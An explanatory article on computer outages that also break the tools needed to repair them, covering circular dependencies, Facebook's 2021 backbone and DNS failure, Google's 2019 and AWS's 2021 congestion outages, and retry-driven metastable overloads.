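# Outages that disable the tools needed to diagnose and repair them

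## What does it mean for an outage to disable its own repair?

An outage is a period when a computer service stops working for the people who rely on it. Engineers end most outages by finding the fault and undoing it, with tools that keep running while the service is down. Sometimes the same cause also stops the tools, and the engineers have to restore them before they can start on the fault. The famous case is Facebook's outage of October 2021, which also broke many of the internal tools that Facebook uses to investigate outages. It was an extreme case of what Courtney Nash, an analyst at a firm that had just released a database of software incidents, called a "common pattern where an incident affects tools that are required to resolve it" in SC Magazine's *The continuity lessons of the Facebook outage*.

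An outage disables its own repair when the fault that breaks the service also breaks part of the recovery path, which is everything people need to end the outage. The recovery path consists of access to the affected systems, a way to see the fault, a way to deliver the fix, a way to coordinate, and enough capacity to restore what the outage destroyed or stopped. The same question comes up later for AI agents (AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps with limited supervision), which might lose their capacity for correction in a similar way.

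### An ordinary repair

Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of the company's published guidance on reliability, describes a repair in which the tools worked. The faulty service let customers create clusters, groups of machines that work as a single pool. At 6:41 one Thursday morning, an automatic check found that attempts to create clusters were failing and paged the on-call engineer in London. She opened a dashboard of live measurements and saw failure rates above 60% in two zones. She declared an incident and opened a chat channel. By 7:24 a colleague in Zurich had posted a notice to customers.

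The team then read the logs and found an error in issuing security certificates. They did not have a plausible cause until 9:56: the program that signs certificates would not start because the stored copy of it was corrupt. They began rebuilding the software to fetch the copy from somewhere else, got 90% of the way, discovered a second place that needed the same change, and started the build again. Meanwhile, another engineer noticed that the corrupt copy came from one of Google's own stores. The engineers responsible for that store deleted the copy at 11:59, and by 12:11 the errors had stopped. Cluster creation in Europe had been failing for 6 hours and 40 minutes.

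Every step of this used a system that could itself have been down. The alert and the dashboard came from monitoring, software that continuously measures a service and raises an alarm when the measurements are abnormal. To act on an alert, an engineer must reach the machines. Her laptop looks up a machine's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses computers use. Her traffic can reach that address because networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each can reach. A login service checks who she is and what she may change. For a known kind of fault, she may follow a runbook, which is written instructions for diagnosis or repair. A deployment system then installs the corrected program or setting, often on thousands of machines.

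The time available for all this can be very short. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, describes a service that aims to be up 99.99% of the time, which permits 53 minutes of downtime a year. After an allowance for failures in the systems it depends on, about 17 minutes remain for each full outage. That allows two minutes for monitoring to raise the alarm, five for someone to start looking, and ten to relieve the problem, but none for restoring the tools.

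Engineers divide large systems into a data plane and a control plane, a distinction that matters in nearly every case. The data plane does the work for users, such as answering requests or carrying traffic, and the control plane creates, configures and changes things. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, explains that the terms come from routers. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules, and its control plane makes and distributes the rules. A virtual machine that is already running belongs to the data plane. To launch a new one, the control plane must find a physical host with room, attach the machine to the network, prepare storage, issue credentials and apply security rules. This complexity makes control planes statistically more likely to fail than data planes, according to AWS. Repairs usually depend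 on the control plane, because a repair is usually a change and changes go through the control plane.

After an outage, the organisation may publish a post-mortem, its own account of what happened, why, and what it plans to fix. Most of what outsiders know about these outages comes from such documents. But *Winter storm STELLA*, SNAFUcatchers' report on a workshop where engineers and researchers analysed three incidents in detail, calls public reports "pale and stale" compared with what insiders know.

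### Five ways to lose the recovery path

1. No access. The engineers cannot reach the broken machines or cannot log in to them. The usual protection is out-of-band access, a way to reach and control equipment that does not use the network the equipment provides. Google's *Emergency Response* tells of a faulty configuration change that crashed most of the company's externally facing systems at once, and many internal applications with them. Some of the engineers on call believed that the office network had failed and moved to secure rooms with backup access.

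2. No view of the fault. The engineers can get in, but the measurements or logs they need are missing. In one of the incidents that SNAFUcatchers studied, a log-processing program had become so slow that machines could no longer send it their log entries. The logs were what the engineers needed in order to understand the slowdown. Worse, each command they typed to investigate generated more log traffic and slowed the system further.

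3. No way to deliver the fix. The cause is known and the correction may be a single line, but the system that would install it is down. SNAFUcatchers also describe, from outside the three incidents, a firm that changed its website up to twenty times a day through automated deployment. It came to treat a failure of the automation as a graver emergency than a failure of the site, since with the automation gone it could not correct anything else.

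4. No way to coordinate. The people who could solve the problem cannot find one another, or cannot tell users what is going on. When a fault logged millions of people out of Google's services in February 2017, the company's teams had been expecting to manage such incidents over Google Hangouts and Google Meet, as Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recount in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. Later that month came the failure of S3, Amazon's storage service, during which Amazon could not update its status page because the page's administration console needed S3.

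5. Restore tools too slow for the scale. The tools run, but they were built for a smaller job. During that S3 outage two subsystems needed a full restart, which nobody had done in the larger regions for many years. The service had grown enormously in the meantime, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* reports that the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. In another incident in Google's chapter, a bug in the automation wiped the disks of machines in small installations around the world. The reinstallation system could not set up thousands of machines at once (a defect held it to two setup tasks per worker machine), and bringing back most of the capacity took three days. Users noticed little, because larger sites took over the traffic.

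The fifth way arguably differs from the others, since a restore tool can be too slow without sharing any component with the service it restores. It belongs here because the size of the outage makes the tool too slow, when it would have been fast enough to restore ten machines.

### One company, one cluster

Suppose that a company of twenty people sells appointment software to dentists and runs nearly everything on one cluster. Written out, its dependencies are few:

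- The booking site needs the cluster.
- The login service needs the cluster.
- The wiki, which holds the runbooks, needs the cluster and the login service.
- The chat server needs the cluster and the login service.
- Repairing the cluster needs the login service, because the cluster's control panel admits nobody without it.

One night a company's cluster runs out of storage and every program on it stops, including the login page, the wiki and the chat. An outside firm runs the company's monitoring, so the on-call engineer still gets the alert by text message. She has seen this problem before and knows she needs to delete some old files and restart the programs, which would take perhaps ten minutes. But she can't get into the control panel because the login page won't load. She can't read the emergency procedure because it is on the wiki, and she has only ever used chat to talk to the colleague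 who built the cluster.

Two lines of the list form a loop, because repairing the cluster requires the login service and the login service requires the cluster. This is a circular dependency, in which A needs B to start or be repaired, and B needs A. The engineer can't get past the login page by remembering the repair procedure. Losing the wiki and the chat server makes the repair harder but doesn't necessarily prevent it, since she might remember the procedure or have a phone number written down.

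The cluster is also a shared dependency, a component that both a service and its recovery path need. A shared dependency can fail without creating a loop. If the booking site and the rented monitoring both relied on one outside DNS provider, a failure there would take down both. But the provider could repair its DNS without either of them, so the site's operators would only have to wait for the fix.

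A paper copy of the control panel password in the office safe would have broken the loop. Engineers call this break-glass access, meaning emergency credentials or procedures that bypass the normal login and approval systems. Without it, the company's ten-minute fault lasts until somebody finds another way in, perhaps by driving to the building where the machines are. Real systems easily get into the same position. *Building emergency pathways in your software (never to be used)* gives the example of a login service that keeps its data in a database cluster, which in turn relies on the login service for authentication. If both stop, neither can restart, because each needs the other to be running.

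### Long outages and unlucky ones

Many outages are long for other reasons. Google's cluster-creation fault lasted most of a working day because it was hard to diagnose. The chat channel, which 41 people joined, still worked, as did the dashboards and the logs.

Recovery can also fail because of its own bugs. *Pilot Execution* (Li, Cai and Lou, 2026) examined 75 failed recoveries in eight widely used systems. The most common root cause, at 37%, was poor handling of the recovery's own state, and weak error handling accounted for another 28%. In one incident, a database server crashed while reading a corrupt file. The system handed the server's work to a healthy one, which read the same file and crashed too, in a cycle that could bring down every server in the cluster. The recovery mechanism kept running but did the wrong thing, so this outage did not disable its own repair. As a rough test,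 an outage disables its own repair if it stops recovery tools that would have worked that day had the service been healthy.

The test also rules out unrelated faults that happen to occur together, which should be rare. Suppose the dentists' cluster is down 0.1% of the time, a little under nine hours a year, and the login service runs on separate machines that are down just as often. If the two fail independently, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 30 seconds. If the login service runs on the cluster instead, it goes down whenever the cluster does, and the overlap is the whole nine hours, roughly a thousand times as long. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases. *The Calculus of Service Availability* warns that the correlation between failures is never zero, and that physical distance is not always a good sign of independence, because a fault in a backbone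 network can affect many sites at once.

It is harder to say how often shared dependencies interfere with repairs. *AID* (2021), a study of dependencies in large cloud systems, reviewed Amazon's published outage summaries and found three outages in which inappropriate dependencies slowed recovery. Such a small count from one company's own accounts shows little more than that the problem recurs.

### Why careful engineers build them

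The dentists' company made a reasonable choice, since it already had a cluster and putting the wiki on it cost almost nothing. Large companies reason the same way with more at stake. Meta (2022), describing a system it built to test recoveries, points out that infrastructure is itself ordinary software that has to run somewhere, receive upgrades, store data and read its settings. A team that refused to share anything would have to build all of that again, probably less well, because the hard cases at large scale are difficult to get right. Meta considers complete isolation impractical and wasteful duplication a problem in its own right. On this view, a shared dependency is acceptable as long as it doesn't hinder recovery. That seems right, but it works only if the team knows which dependencies would.

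Companies also use their own products. GitHub, which hosts source code for millions of programmers, keeps its own code on github.com, partly so that its staff can try out changes before customers get them. This meant that "to deploy GitHub, we needed GitHub", as the company put it, so it keeps a separate copy of the code. Other circular dependencies are harder to spot. GitHub also describes a repair script that runs a tool already on the machine's disk. The script appears to depend on nothing outside the machine, but the tool checks github.com for updates whenever it starts, so the script may hang when the site is down.

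Nobody creates such a dependency on purpose, and many appear after the design is finished. Meta found that routine upgrades to new versions of the Python programming language had made recovery tools depend on obscure services, and that new permission checks had tied emergency utilities to the company's web front end. DNS fails so rarely that engineers forget it is a remote system, and people can overlook their dependence on any reliable service in the same way. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes Google servers meant only for testing, whose support team had a full business day to respond to a problem. The servers were convenient and stayed up, so experimental services that used them gradually became critical. People learned of this when the servers went down for a few hours.

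SNAFUcatchers call this kind of liability "dark debt". It lies in the interactions between parts, so inspecting the parts one at a time does not reveal it, and it looks obvious afterwards mainly because of hindsight. Tools for tracking dependencies help, but they do not catch everything. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at Meta, which had such tools at the time. Meta's scheduler, the program that starts and stops jobs across a cluster, needs a particular data store to run. A separate, higher-level scheduler was supposed to manage such stores, but one of them had come under the control of the scheduler that needed it. This caused no trouble until a faulty release made the scheduler stop jobs it should have left running. It stopped the data store and then failed without it. The engineers could not withdraw the release in the normal way because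 that required a working scheduler.

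## How did Facebook's 2021 outage lock out its own engineers?

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers were doing routine maintenance on the company's backbone, the private fibre-optic network that links its buildings around the world. At 15:39 UTC, traffic from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp collapsed, according to measurements in Madory (2021), *Facebook's historic outage, explained*. The apps were down for about six hours, or seven counting the time until most people could use them again. Almost everything known about what happened inside Facebook comes from a post-mortem that Santosh Janardhan, the vice-president in charge of its infrastructure, published the next day.

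### One command

The backbone connects Facebook's large data centres, which hold the data and do the heavy computing, to smaller sites that relay requests from users' phones to the data centres and return the answers. Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a cable or update a router. Facebook says that during one of these jobs, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity took down all of its connections. Every data centre lost contact with the others and with the internet.

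Facebook had a tool that audits such commands and should have stopped this one, but a bug in the tool let it through. The company has not said what the bug was. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool for *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, a spokesman replied that Facebook had nothing to share beyond its post.

Almost as little is known about the command. TechTarget's *3 lessons from the 2021 Facebook outage for network pros* says that an engineer mistyped it, and attributes this to Janardhan. But Janardhan's post says only that the system managing backbone capacity triggered the outage and that "a command was issued", so it is unclear whether a person typed anything. The best clue is the title of a conference talk by a Meta manager, Richard (2022), *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Draining a router means moving traffic off it so that people can work on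 it. The command probably drained every backbone router at once, although only a few are meant to be drained at a time.

Fred Cohen, a security researcher, told Communications of the ACM that "no single act should have this level of consequence" and called Facebook negligent. That is a strong word given how little outsiders know about the company's other checks, but his complaint is hard to answer, since one bug in one tool was apparently enough to let a maintenance job take down the whole network. ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021) adds that networks of this type can normally survive losing some of their parts. Facebook seems to have given up some of that protection by controlling all the parts centrally.

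### A sensible rule, applied everywhere at once

The smaller sites also house Facebook's DNS servers. Facebook announces routes to these servers through BGP so that other networks can find them. It had set up the servers to withdraw their routes whenever they could not reach the data centres, because a site cut off from them probably had a bad network connection. When the backbone went down, no site could reach a data centre, so all the servers withdrew their routes. They were still running, but DNS queries could no longer reach them.

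The rule makes sense when only one site loses its link to the data centres. Suppose forty sites announce the same addresses, so that each query goes to a nearby site. (ThousandEyes infers that Facebook used this kind of arrangement, called anycast.) If the disconnected site withdraws its route, its queries go to the next site along and users barely notice. If it kept announcing the route, it would keep receiving queries from users it could not serve properly.

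But the rule only works if another site can take over, and nothing in Facebook's description suggests that the servers checked for one. A server can't determine from its own lost connection to the data centres whether it alone is cut off or all forty sites are. Ethan Katz-Bassett, a Columbia University professor, said in Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* that withdrawal may be fine when one router has a problem, but it "disconnects everything when they all are having problems at once". A safer rule might exempt a few servers, so that they keep answering with the last addresses they had.

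The DNS withdrawal probably made little difference to ordinary users, because the apps could not have worked without the data centres anyway. Medina (2021), in *Facebook Outage Analysis*, found connection errors around the world just before DNS failed and for some time after it came back. One broad route, covering two of Facebook's four name servers, stayed up throughout, but traffic that followed it stopped at the edge of Facebook's network. Medina acknowledges that this route may never have been set up to serve DNS, but a broken internal network would have had the same effect.

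The withdrawal did more harm to the engineers. Facebook says the total loss of DNS broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Some of those tools may have been unreachable anyway because they ran in the data centres, so it is hard to tell how many would still have been usable if the DNS servers had kept answering.

Switching to an outside DNS provider during the outage would not have restored service quickly. Other networks store copies of DNS answers for a set time. According to APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes*, Facebook set short lifetimes for its addresses, so the stored copies soon expired and facebook.com vanished almost at once. The records that list which name servers to ask lasted much longer. Medina found that they were valid for 48 hours, so some users might have kept querying Facebook's dead servers for two days after a switch. Facebook would have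 needed a second provider before the outage. Amazon already kept the records for amazon.com with two outside companies, although it sells its own DNS service.

At Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service, engineers at first suspected their own equipment. Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, recall opening an internal incident at 15:51 because look-ups of facebook.com were failing. They were about to post on Cloudflare's status page when they realised that the fault was Facebook's. These are the main timings that observers recorded from outside:

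| Time (UTC) | What happened | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| 15:39 | Traffic falls and Facebook withdraws routes | Madory; Medina |
| About 15:50 | Cloudflare's service can no longer look up facebook.com | Martinho and Strickx |
| 15:53:47 | The last links to one name server's addresses disappear from a public record of routes | ThousandEyes |
| About 21:00 | Routes start to return | Madory; Martinho and Strickx |
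| 21:20 | Cloudflare's service can look up facebook.com again | Martinho and Strickx |
| 22:45 | Most users can reach Facebook | Medina |

The early times differ partly because a withdrawn route does not disappear everywhere at once. Medina says this can take up to ten minutes, depending on the internet provider.

### Both remote ways in were gone

Engineers normally work on data centre equipment over the network, which was down. Facebook had out-of-band access for this situation, but Janardhan says that "our primary and out-of-band network access was down" and then describes sending people to the buildings. TechTarget noted at the time that Facebook did not explain why its out-of-band network failed. ThousandEyes concluded that the company did not seem to have one, but Janardhan's wording implies that it existed and did not work.

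The post-mortem's most important omission is why the out-of-band network failed. The network may have run partly over the backbone and failed with it, or its lines may have worked but engineers could not log in. Medina suggests something like the second explanation for Facebook's network controls in general, which may have depended on a login service that itself needed DNS. A company with the first problem has to buy separate lines, while one with the second might need only emergency passwords and a printed list of addresses. Without knowing which problem Facebook had, other companies can't learn much from the case about how to build their own out-of-band networks.

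Press reports describe the lockout in more detail, but on weaker evidence. Krebs on Security (2021) cites a source who had spoken with someone on the recovery effort. According to this source, the faulty change stopped Facebook's remote staff, who were then the majority, from undoing it. People inside the buildings were near the equipment but couldn't use the internal tools, which relied on Facebook domain names that had stopped working.

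*Facebook Down* (2021), a mailing-list thread, quotes a Reddit post whose writer claimed to belong to Facebook's response team. The writer said the company had to bring together people with physical access to the routers, people who knew how to log in to them, and people who knew what to do once logged in. The writer partly blamed lower staffing in the data centres for the difficulty. Nobody has verified the post, but it fits Janardhan's account of the time needed to get people on site and able to work.

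Employees outside the repair effort also lost most of their tools. *A sudden, prolonged outage shakes Facebook, and the world* (2021), a New York Times report, quotes an internal memo from the company's security team about an outage "affecting all Facebook internal systems and tools". Workplace, the internal version of Facebook that staff used to communicate, was down, and some staff had trouble making calls from their work phones. Heath (2021), in *Locked out and totally down*, reports that employees could email one another but not anyone outside the company. Google Docs and Zoom were working normally, but staff needed their work accounts to log in. Those who had logged in to Google Docs before the outage kept their access. Others used FaceTime and Discord.

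### Getting into the buildings

Facebook confirms that it sent engineers to its data centres to find the fault and restart the systems, but security measures delayed their work. The buildings are hard to enter by design, and the routers and other hardware are hard to alter even from inside, to stop an intruder who gets that far. The engineers had to go through special procedures for secure access before they could work on the equipment, confirm what was wrong and bring the backbone back online.

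The team that restored service went to Santa Clara, California, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in the New York Times report. An internal memo described the team's task as a "manual reset" of servers. The company's post does not name a site.

The post also does not mention door badges, which became the best-known detail of the outage. The New York Times reported that some employees could not get into offices and conference rooms because their digital badges had stopped working, and that security engineers said they couldn't reach server areas to assess the outage. SFist's *Facebook employee ID badges weren't even working so they couldn't get in* (2021) went further, reporting that the badges had kept staff from repairing the servers. This is plausible. Justine Sherry, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, speculated in Popular Science that the doors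 checked each badge against a database on Facebook's own servers, in which case the locks also needed the network. But badge failures at offices do not show that badges delayed the repair team. Janardhan blames the data centres' security in general, which could slow people down even if every badge worked.

As far as anyone has established, engineers did not cut their way in. At 9:06 that evening, Eastern time, Heath's article was updated with a report, described as confirmed, that someone had used an angle grinder to reach the server cages. The claim was removed nineteen minutes later, after the reporter behind it withdrew the confirmation. The next day, when a member of a mailing list for network operators mentioned opening doors with a fire axe, Niels (2021) replied with a correction that the reporter Mike Isaac had posted on Twitter. Isaac wrote that the team had trouble with physical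 security but "did not need to use a saw/ grinder".

### Switching back on without another crash

Restoring the backbone reconnected the data centre regions, but the engineers had to be careful not to resume services too quickly. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, because idle machines use less electricity. (Thirty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 25,000 American homes.) A sudden return of that load could have damaged the power supply. It also threatened the caches, which store frequently used data and answer requests that would otherwise go to the main databases.

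When phones and browsers cannot get an answer, they try again automatically, and people reload the page or restart the app. The resulting flood of repeated requests, called a retry storm, adds to the overload. Martinho and Strickx reported that DNS queries rose to thirty times the usual level during the outage. As Facebook came back, Madory saw a surge in delays on WhatsApp and estimated that more than a billion users were probably trying to reconnect at once. Facebook's own staff could have added to the load. In an email that Heath saw, the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked anyone not working on the recovery to be patient and not "rush to reload everything".

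Facebook had practised restoring services in "storm" drills, in which engineers deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline and deal with the consequences. Janardhan credits the drills with giving staff the experience to bring services back in stages, and there were no further system-wide failures. Restoration was also quick compared with the lockout and repair, which took up roughly three quarters of the time. Routes returned after about five hours and twenty minutes, and most users were back an hour and three quarters later. Facebook had never run a storm that took the global backbone offline, which may be why nobody had learned that the out-of-band network would fail too.

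Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later that month, handled a more recent failure better. Lopreiato and colleagues, who described the scheduler that stopped its own data store, say that the faulty release had reached only one data centre, so the engineers could send its users elsewhere while they worked. Unlike in 2021, the engineers also had another way to deliver the fix. They used a tool that starts programs without a scheduler to run a temporary copy with the faulty code switched off. Meta dates what appears to be the same incident to March 2025 and says that it contained the problem within minutes.

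### Was the security worth the delay?

Janardhan defends the security hardening that slowed his engineers down. It was meant to keep out attackers, but Facebook caused this outage by its own mistake. "I believe a tradeoff like this is worth it", he writes, because the company gets much better security every day in return for a slower recovery from what he hopes is a rare event.

The argument is reasonable for the buildings. A router that a stranger could easily reconfigure by hand would be a constant risk, and an outage of this size might happen once in many years. But the delay was expensive. ThousandEyes cites estimates of $60 million to $100 million in lost revenue, or $10 million to $17 million for each of the six hours, excluding losses at businesses that depend on Facebook for orders. Janardhan does not say how long the travel, entry procedures and diagnosis each took, so nobody outside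 the company can work out how much of the loss was due to security.

Janardhan's critics were more concerned with what had gone wrong before engineers reached the data centers. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that, taken at face value, Janardhan's account meant an intruder could bring down the global network with a single command. If so, the physical security protected against one kind of attack while a much easier one remained possible. APNIC Labs wanted Facebook to run its controls on separate infrastructure, with its own routes and domain names, and thought a company of Facebook's size could afford to. APNIC Labs was responding to a much less detailed first statement, before the full post-mortem came out, but the later disclosure that out-of-band access had failed strengthens its criticism.

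Janardhan's trade-off doesn't fully address this point. Physical security at the buildings became the bottleneck only because both remote routes had already failed, and he doesn't claim that security caused those failures. It may have helped disable the out-of-band route, if emergency logins had to pass through a central service for safety. Otherwise, Facebook could have kept the same physical security at its data centres and still recovered faster with an out-of-band network that did not fail along with the backbone.

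## How can a congested network block the people trying to clear it?

Engineers' tools share links with other traffic, so congestion delays their requests or makes them fail. Some requests still get through, so a login might succeed on the third try, or a graph might load without the last ten minutes of data. Facebook's engineers, by contrast, had no network to work with. Google had a congestion outage on 2 June 2019, and AWS had one on 7 December 2021. Both companies published detailed reports within days.

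### Google loses half its capacity

Google runs its network's control plane as jobs on several clusters in each location, so that the failure of one cluster does no harm. Other software automates maintenance, such as changes to a building's power supply. It lists the jobs on the affected machines and either moves them elsewhere or stops them until the work is done.

Google Cloud (2019) blames two wrong settings and a bug for the outage. One setting caused maintenance to stop the network control jobs, and the other exposed the clusters running them to a rare type of maintenance. Neither setting normally causes trouble, but the bug allowed the maintenance automation to stop several clusters at once, even in different places. At 11:45 a.m. Pacific time that Sunday, maintenance began in one location, and the automation stopped network control jobs in several.

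Google designs its network to "fail static", which means it keeps running for a while without its control plane. The network did this for a few minutes, and then the BGP routes between the affected locations disappeared. The regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity, according to *An update on Sunday's service disruption* (Treynor Sloss, 2019), and the remaining capacity could not carry all the traffic.

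Monitoring alerted engineers within two minutes, but their debugging tools kept failing as they competed for the congested network. Under Google's backup plans, some engineers travelled to secure facilities designed to withstand the worst failures, and the company lowered the priority of less critical traffic to make room. Google says carrying out these plans added to the debugging time. Engineers also found it hard to tell which customers the outage affected. Even in its final report, Google could only estimate the losses on some connections because the congestion had disturbed the measurements.

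The network had already been automatically dropping large transfers that could wait and keeping small urgent ones, "much as urgent packages may be couriered by bicycle", as Treynor Sloss puts it. This worked well for Google Search, which slowed only slightly and briefly. It evidently didn't protect the debugging tools well enough, though neither account explains how the network ranked them.

The timings in the report divide the outage into four stages:

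| Time (Pacific) | What the engineers were doing | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45–13:01 | Finding the cause | 76 |
| 13:01–14:03 | Restarting the control plane and rebuilding its configuration | 62 |
| 14:03–15:19 | Distributing the configuration, before any capacity returned | 76 |
| 15:19–16:10 | Bringing back the rest of the capacity | 51 |

More than two-thirds of the outage came after the engineers knew the cause. They halted the maintenance automation at 13:01, but by then every copy of the control plane in several locations had stopped and the configuration data was gone. The engineers had to rebuild and redistribute the data, and Treynor Sloss says the congestion slowed this work too. In his statement, published the next day, he also says that teams identified the cause of the congestion "quickly". That seems inconsistent with the 76 minutes it took, unless he meant that they soon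 saw the missing capacity without knowing what had removed it. Google's target for the whole repair was a few minutes.

In three regions, the control plane for customers' private connections had also gone into a protective state meant to shield working connections from bad changes. The engineers had to intervene to get it out of that state.

Most Google users noticed little. YouTube views fell by 2.5% for an hour, and about 1% of active Gmail users, still millions of people, had problems. Companies that rented Google's computers in the affected regions fared much worse. In one region, 96% of requests to Google's storage service failed. Google promised to have the control plane save its configuration, which it expected to make recovery about ten times as fast. It also promised to test its emergency tools against this kind of network failure.

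### AWS loses sight of its own network

AWS ran many of its tools on a separate network, but that network became congested. Customers' applications and most AWS services run on the main network. The separate, internal network hosts services that other AWS services rely on, including monitoring, internal DNS, authorisation and parts of the control plane for EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Networking devices connect the two networks.

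At 7:30 a.m. Pacific time on 7 December 2021, an automated process in AWS's Northern Virginia region began adding capacity to a service on the main network. AWS (2021) says this caused many clients on the internal network to behave unexpectedly, opening so many connections that they overwhelmed the devices between the two networks. Communication slowed and requests failed, so the clients retried, which added more traffic.

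The congestion immediately cut off the operators' live monitoring data. They turned to logs and first found a rise in internal DNS errors. Because almost everything depends on DNS, and its traffic seemed to be adding to the congestion, they moved it to less crowded paths, finishing at 9:28. The DNS errors stopped and several services improved, but the devices were still congested and the monitoring data was still missing. The operators had spent nearly two hours on what was at most part of the problem. With live data, they might have found the main sources of traffic sooner.

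They then moved the heaviest traffic to dedicated devices, switched off some services that used a lot of the network, and added capacity. This went slowly, partly because the deployment systems also ran on the internal network. The operators were also careful because most customers' applications were still running and a hasty change could have broken them. The network devices recovered fully at 2:22 PM, almost seven hours after the surge began.

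The congestion also limited what customers could see and do. It interfered with switching AWS's public status page to a standby region, and AWS could not update the page until 8:22 AM. From 7:33 AM to 2:25 PM it also disrupted the support centre, where customers open cases to ask AWS for help. Many customers could not log in to the console they use to manage their systems, and their own monitoring data arrived late. Until 2:30 PM they could not change their DNS records with AWS, which companies commonly do to send users to a working copy of a site elsewhere. A company whose machines were already running might have been almost unaffected if it did not need to change anything.

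API Gateway, an AWS service that passes requests to customers' programs, had a similar problem. Many of its servers could be fixed only by replacing them. An automated process normally does this, but it needs new machines from EC2, which could not reliably supply them. API Gateway did not recover for most customers until 4:37 PM, more than two hours after the network did.

### Why retries make congestion worse

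Automatic retries are useful when a failure is isolated. If one request in a thousand gets lost, the client sends it again and nobody notices. But when most requests fail, resending them produces a retry storm like the one during Facebook's outage.

The usual protection is back-off, which makes a client wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Engineers often add a random delay so that clients don't all retry at the same moment. AWS's clients had well-tested back-off, but a hidden defect stopped it from working properly that morning. The code had been in use for many years, but the scaling process triggered behaviour that AWS had never observed.

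*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per step while 30 new ones arrive, with clients retrying every four steps. The server recovers after a mild surge, but after a severe one the backlog grows without limit, even though demand has returned to normal. In this model, back-off, where clients wait longer before each successive retry, removes the failure. Serving original requests before retries also removes it, with shorter waits for clients than back-off. Retries then get only the leftover capacity, so an engineer whose first attempt had failed would also be at the back of the queue, though only until the backlog cleared.

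### The odds of a ten-step repair

Suppose a link can serve 1,000 requests a second and receives 800 new ones. Clients retry a failed request up to three times, so each request gets at most four attempts. A brief surge overloads the link and then ends.

Retries alone can't keep this link congested if it still serves requests at its full rate. It completes 1,000 requests every second, however many attempts arrive, and completed requests aren't retried. Only 800 new requests arrive each second, so the backlog shrinks until the link recovers.

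But overload usually reduces the useful work a system does. A server may spend much of its time answering retries of requests it has already served, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out. So suppose that whenever more than 1,000 attempts a second arrive, useful service drops to 300. Let f be the share of attempts that fail. A request fails for good only if all four attempts fail, which happens with probability f⁴. Once the traffic has settled, the number of requests that eventually succeed each second must equal the 300 that the link can serve:

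800 × (1 − f⁴) = 300, so f⁴ = 0.625 and f ≈ 0.889.

Each fresh request leads on average to 1 + f + f² + f³ attempts, because each retry happens only if all earlier attempts failed. That is about 3.4 attempts per request, or roughly 2,700 a second in total, of which about 11% succeed. The link stays overloaded even though the surge is over and fresh demand is well within its normal capacity.

Suppose an engineer runs a repair command over this link. The command needs ten requests in a row, for instance to look up an address, log in, fetch the current settings and send new ones. With four attempts, each request has a 37.5% chance of succeeding, so all ten succeed with probability 0.375¹⁰, or about 5 times in 100,000. She would have to run the command about 18,000 times, on average, to get it through once. A user whose page needs only one request gets it more than a third of the time.

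This calculation treats each failure as independent. Real congestion comes and goes, so all ten requests might get through together during a quiet moment, and the real odds of success could be much better. Each extra step still lowers those odds, which is a reason to keep emergency tools simple.

The example also shows why such an overload is hard to end. Fresh demand must fall to about 395 requests a second, half the normal load, before total attempts drop below 1,000 and the link returns to its full rate. Reducing the limit from three retries to one would still leave about 1,430 attempts a second, while stopping retries altogether would leave 800, which the link can handle.

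### Overloads that outlast their cause

Engineers had seen such overloads for years and called them names like "death spiral" and "persistent congestion". *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) grouped them as metastable failures, meaning overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. Its examples were simplified from failures at Facebook. In this account, a system first becomes vulnerable, usually because running it close to its limits is cheaper. A trigger then overloads it, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded. Writing on Marc's Blog (2021), AWS engineer Marc Brooker welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

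A database with a cache is a simple example of the vulnerability. The database can answer 300 requests a second, and a cache that handles 90% of requests lets the whole system serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Its answers come too late to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

Bronson and colleagues said the pattern was common but gave no counts. The first counts came in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022). Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in more than 600 public post-mortems and added one they had studied from inside Twitter. The 22 failures came from 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common. At least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade were metastable, including the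 one in December 2021.

Judging by these numbers, metastable failures seem rare among outages in general and much less rare among the worst ones. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) comes to the same view. The evidence is thin, though, because companies publish reports mainly on severe outages. The reports also vary in detail, so Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. The figure of four out of fifteen comes from a small sample of outages at one company.

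Google's outage of June 2019 is not among the 21. Its network was congested because it had lost capacity, and traffic flowed again once that capacity came back. AWS still had all its devices, but retries kept them busy. An engineer who can barely load a graph may not be able to tell which kind of congestion she is dealing with. The remedies overlap, but restoring lost capacity may not be enough to stop a retry storm.

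In more than half of the cases Huang and colleagues studied, engineers shed load, for example by refusing some requests. It is hard to know how much to shed. At Twitter, a load test on a busy day filled a service's queues, and clearing unused data from memory then took so much time that the queues grew further. Operators reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes, until they restarted the service.

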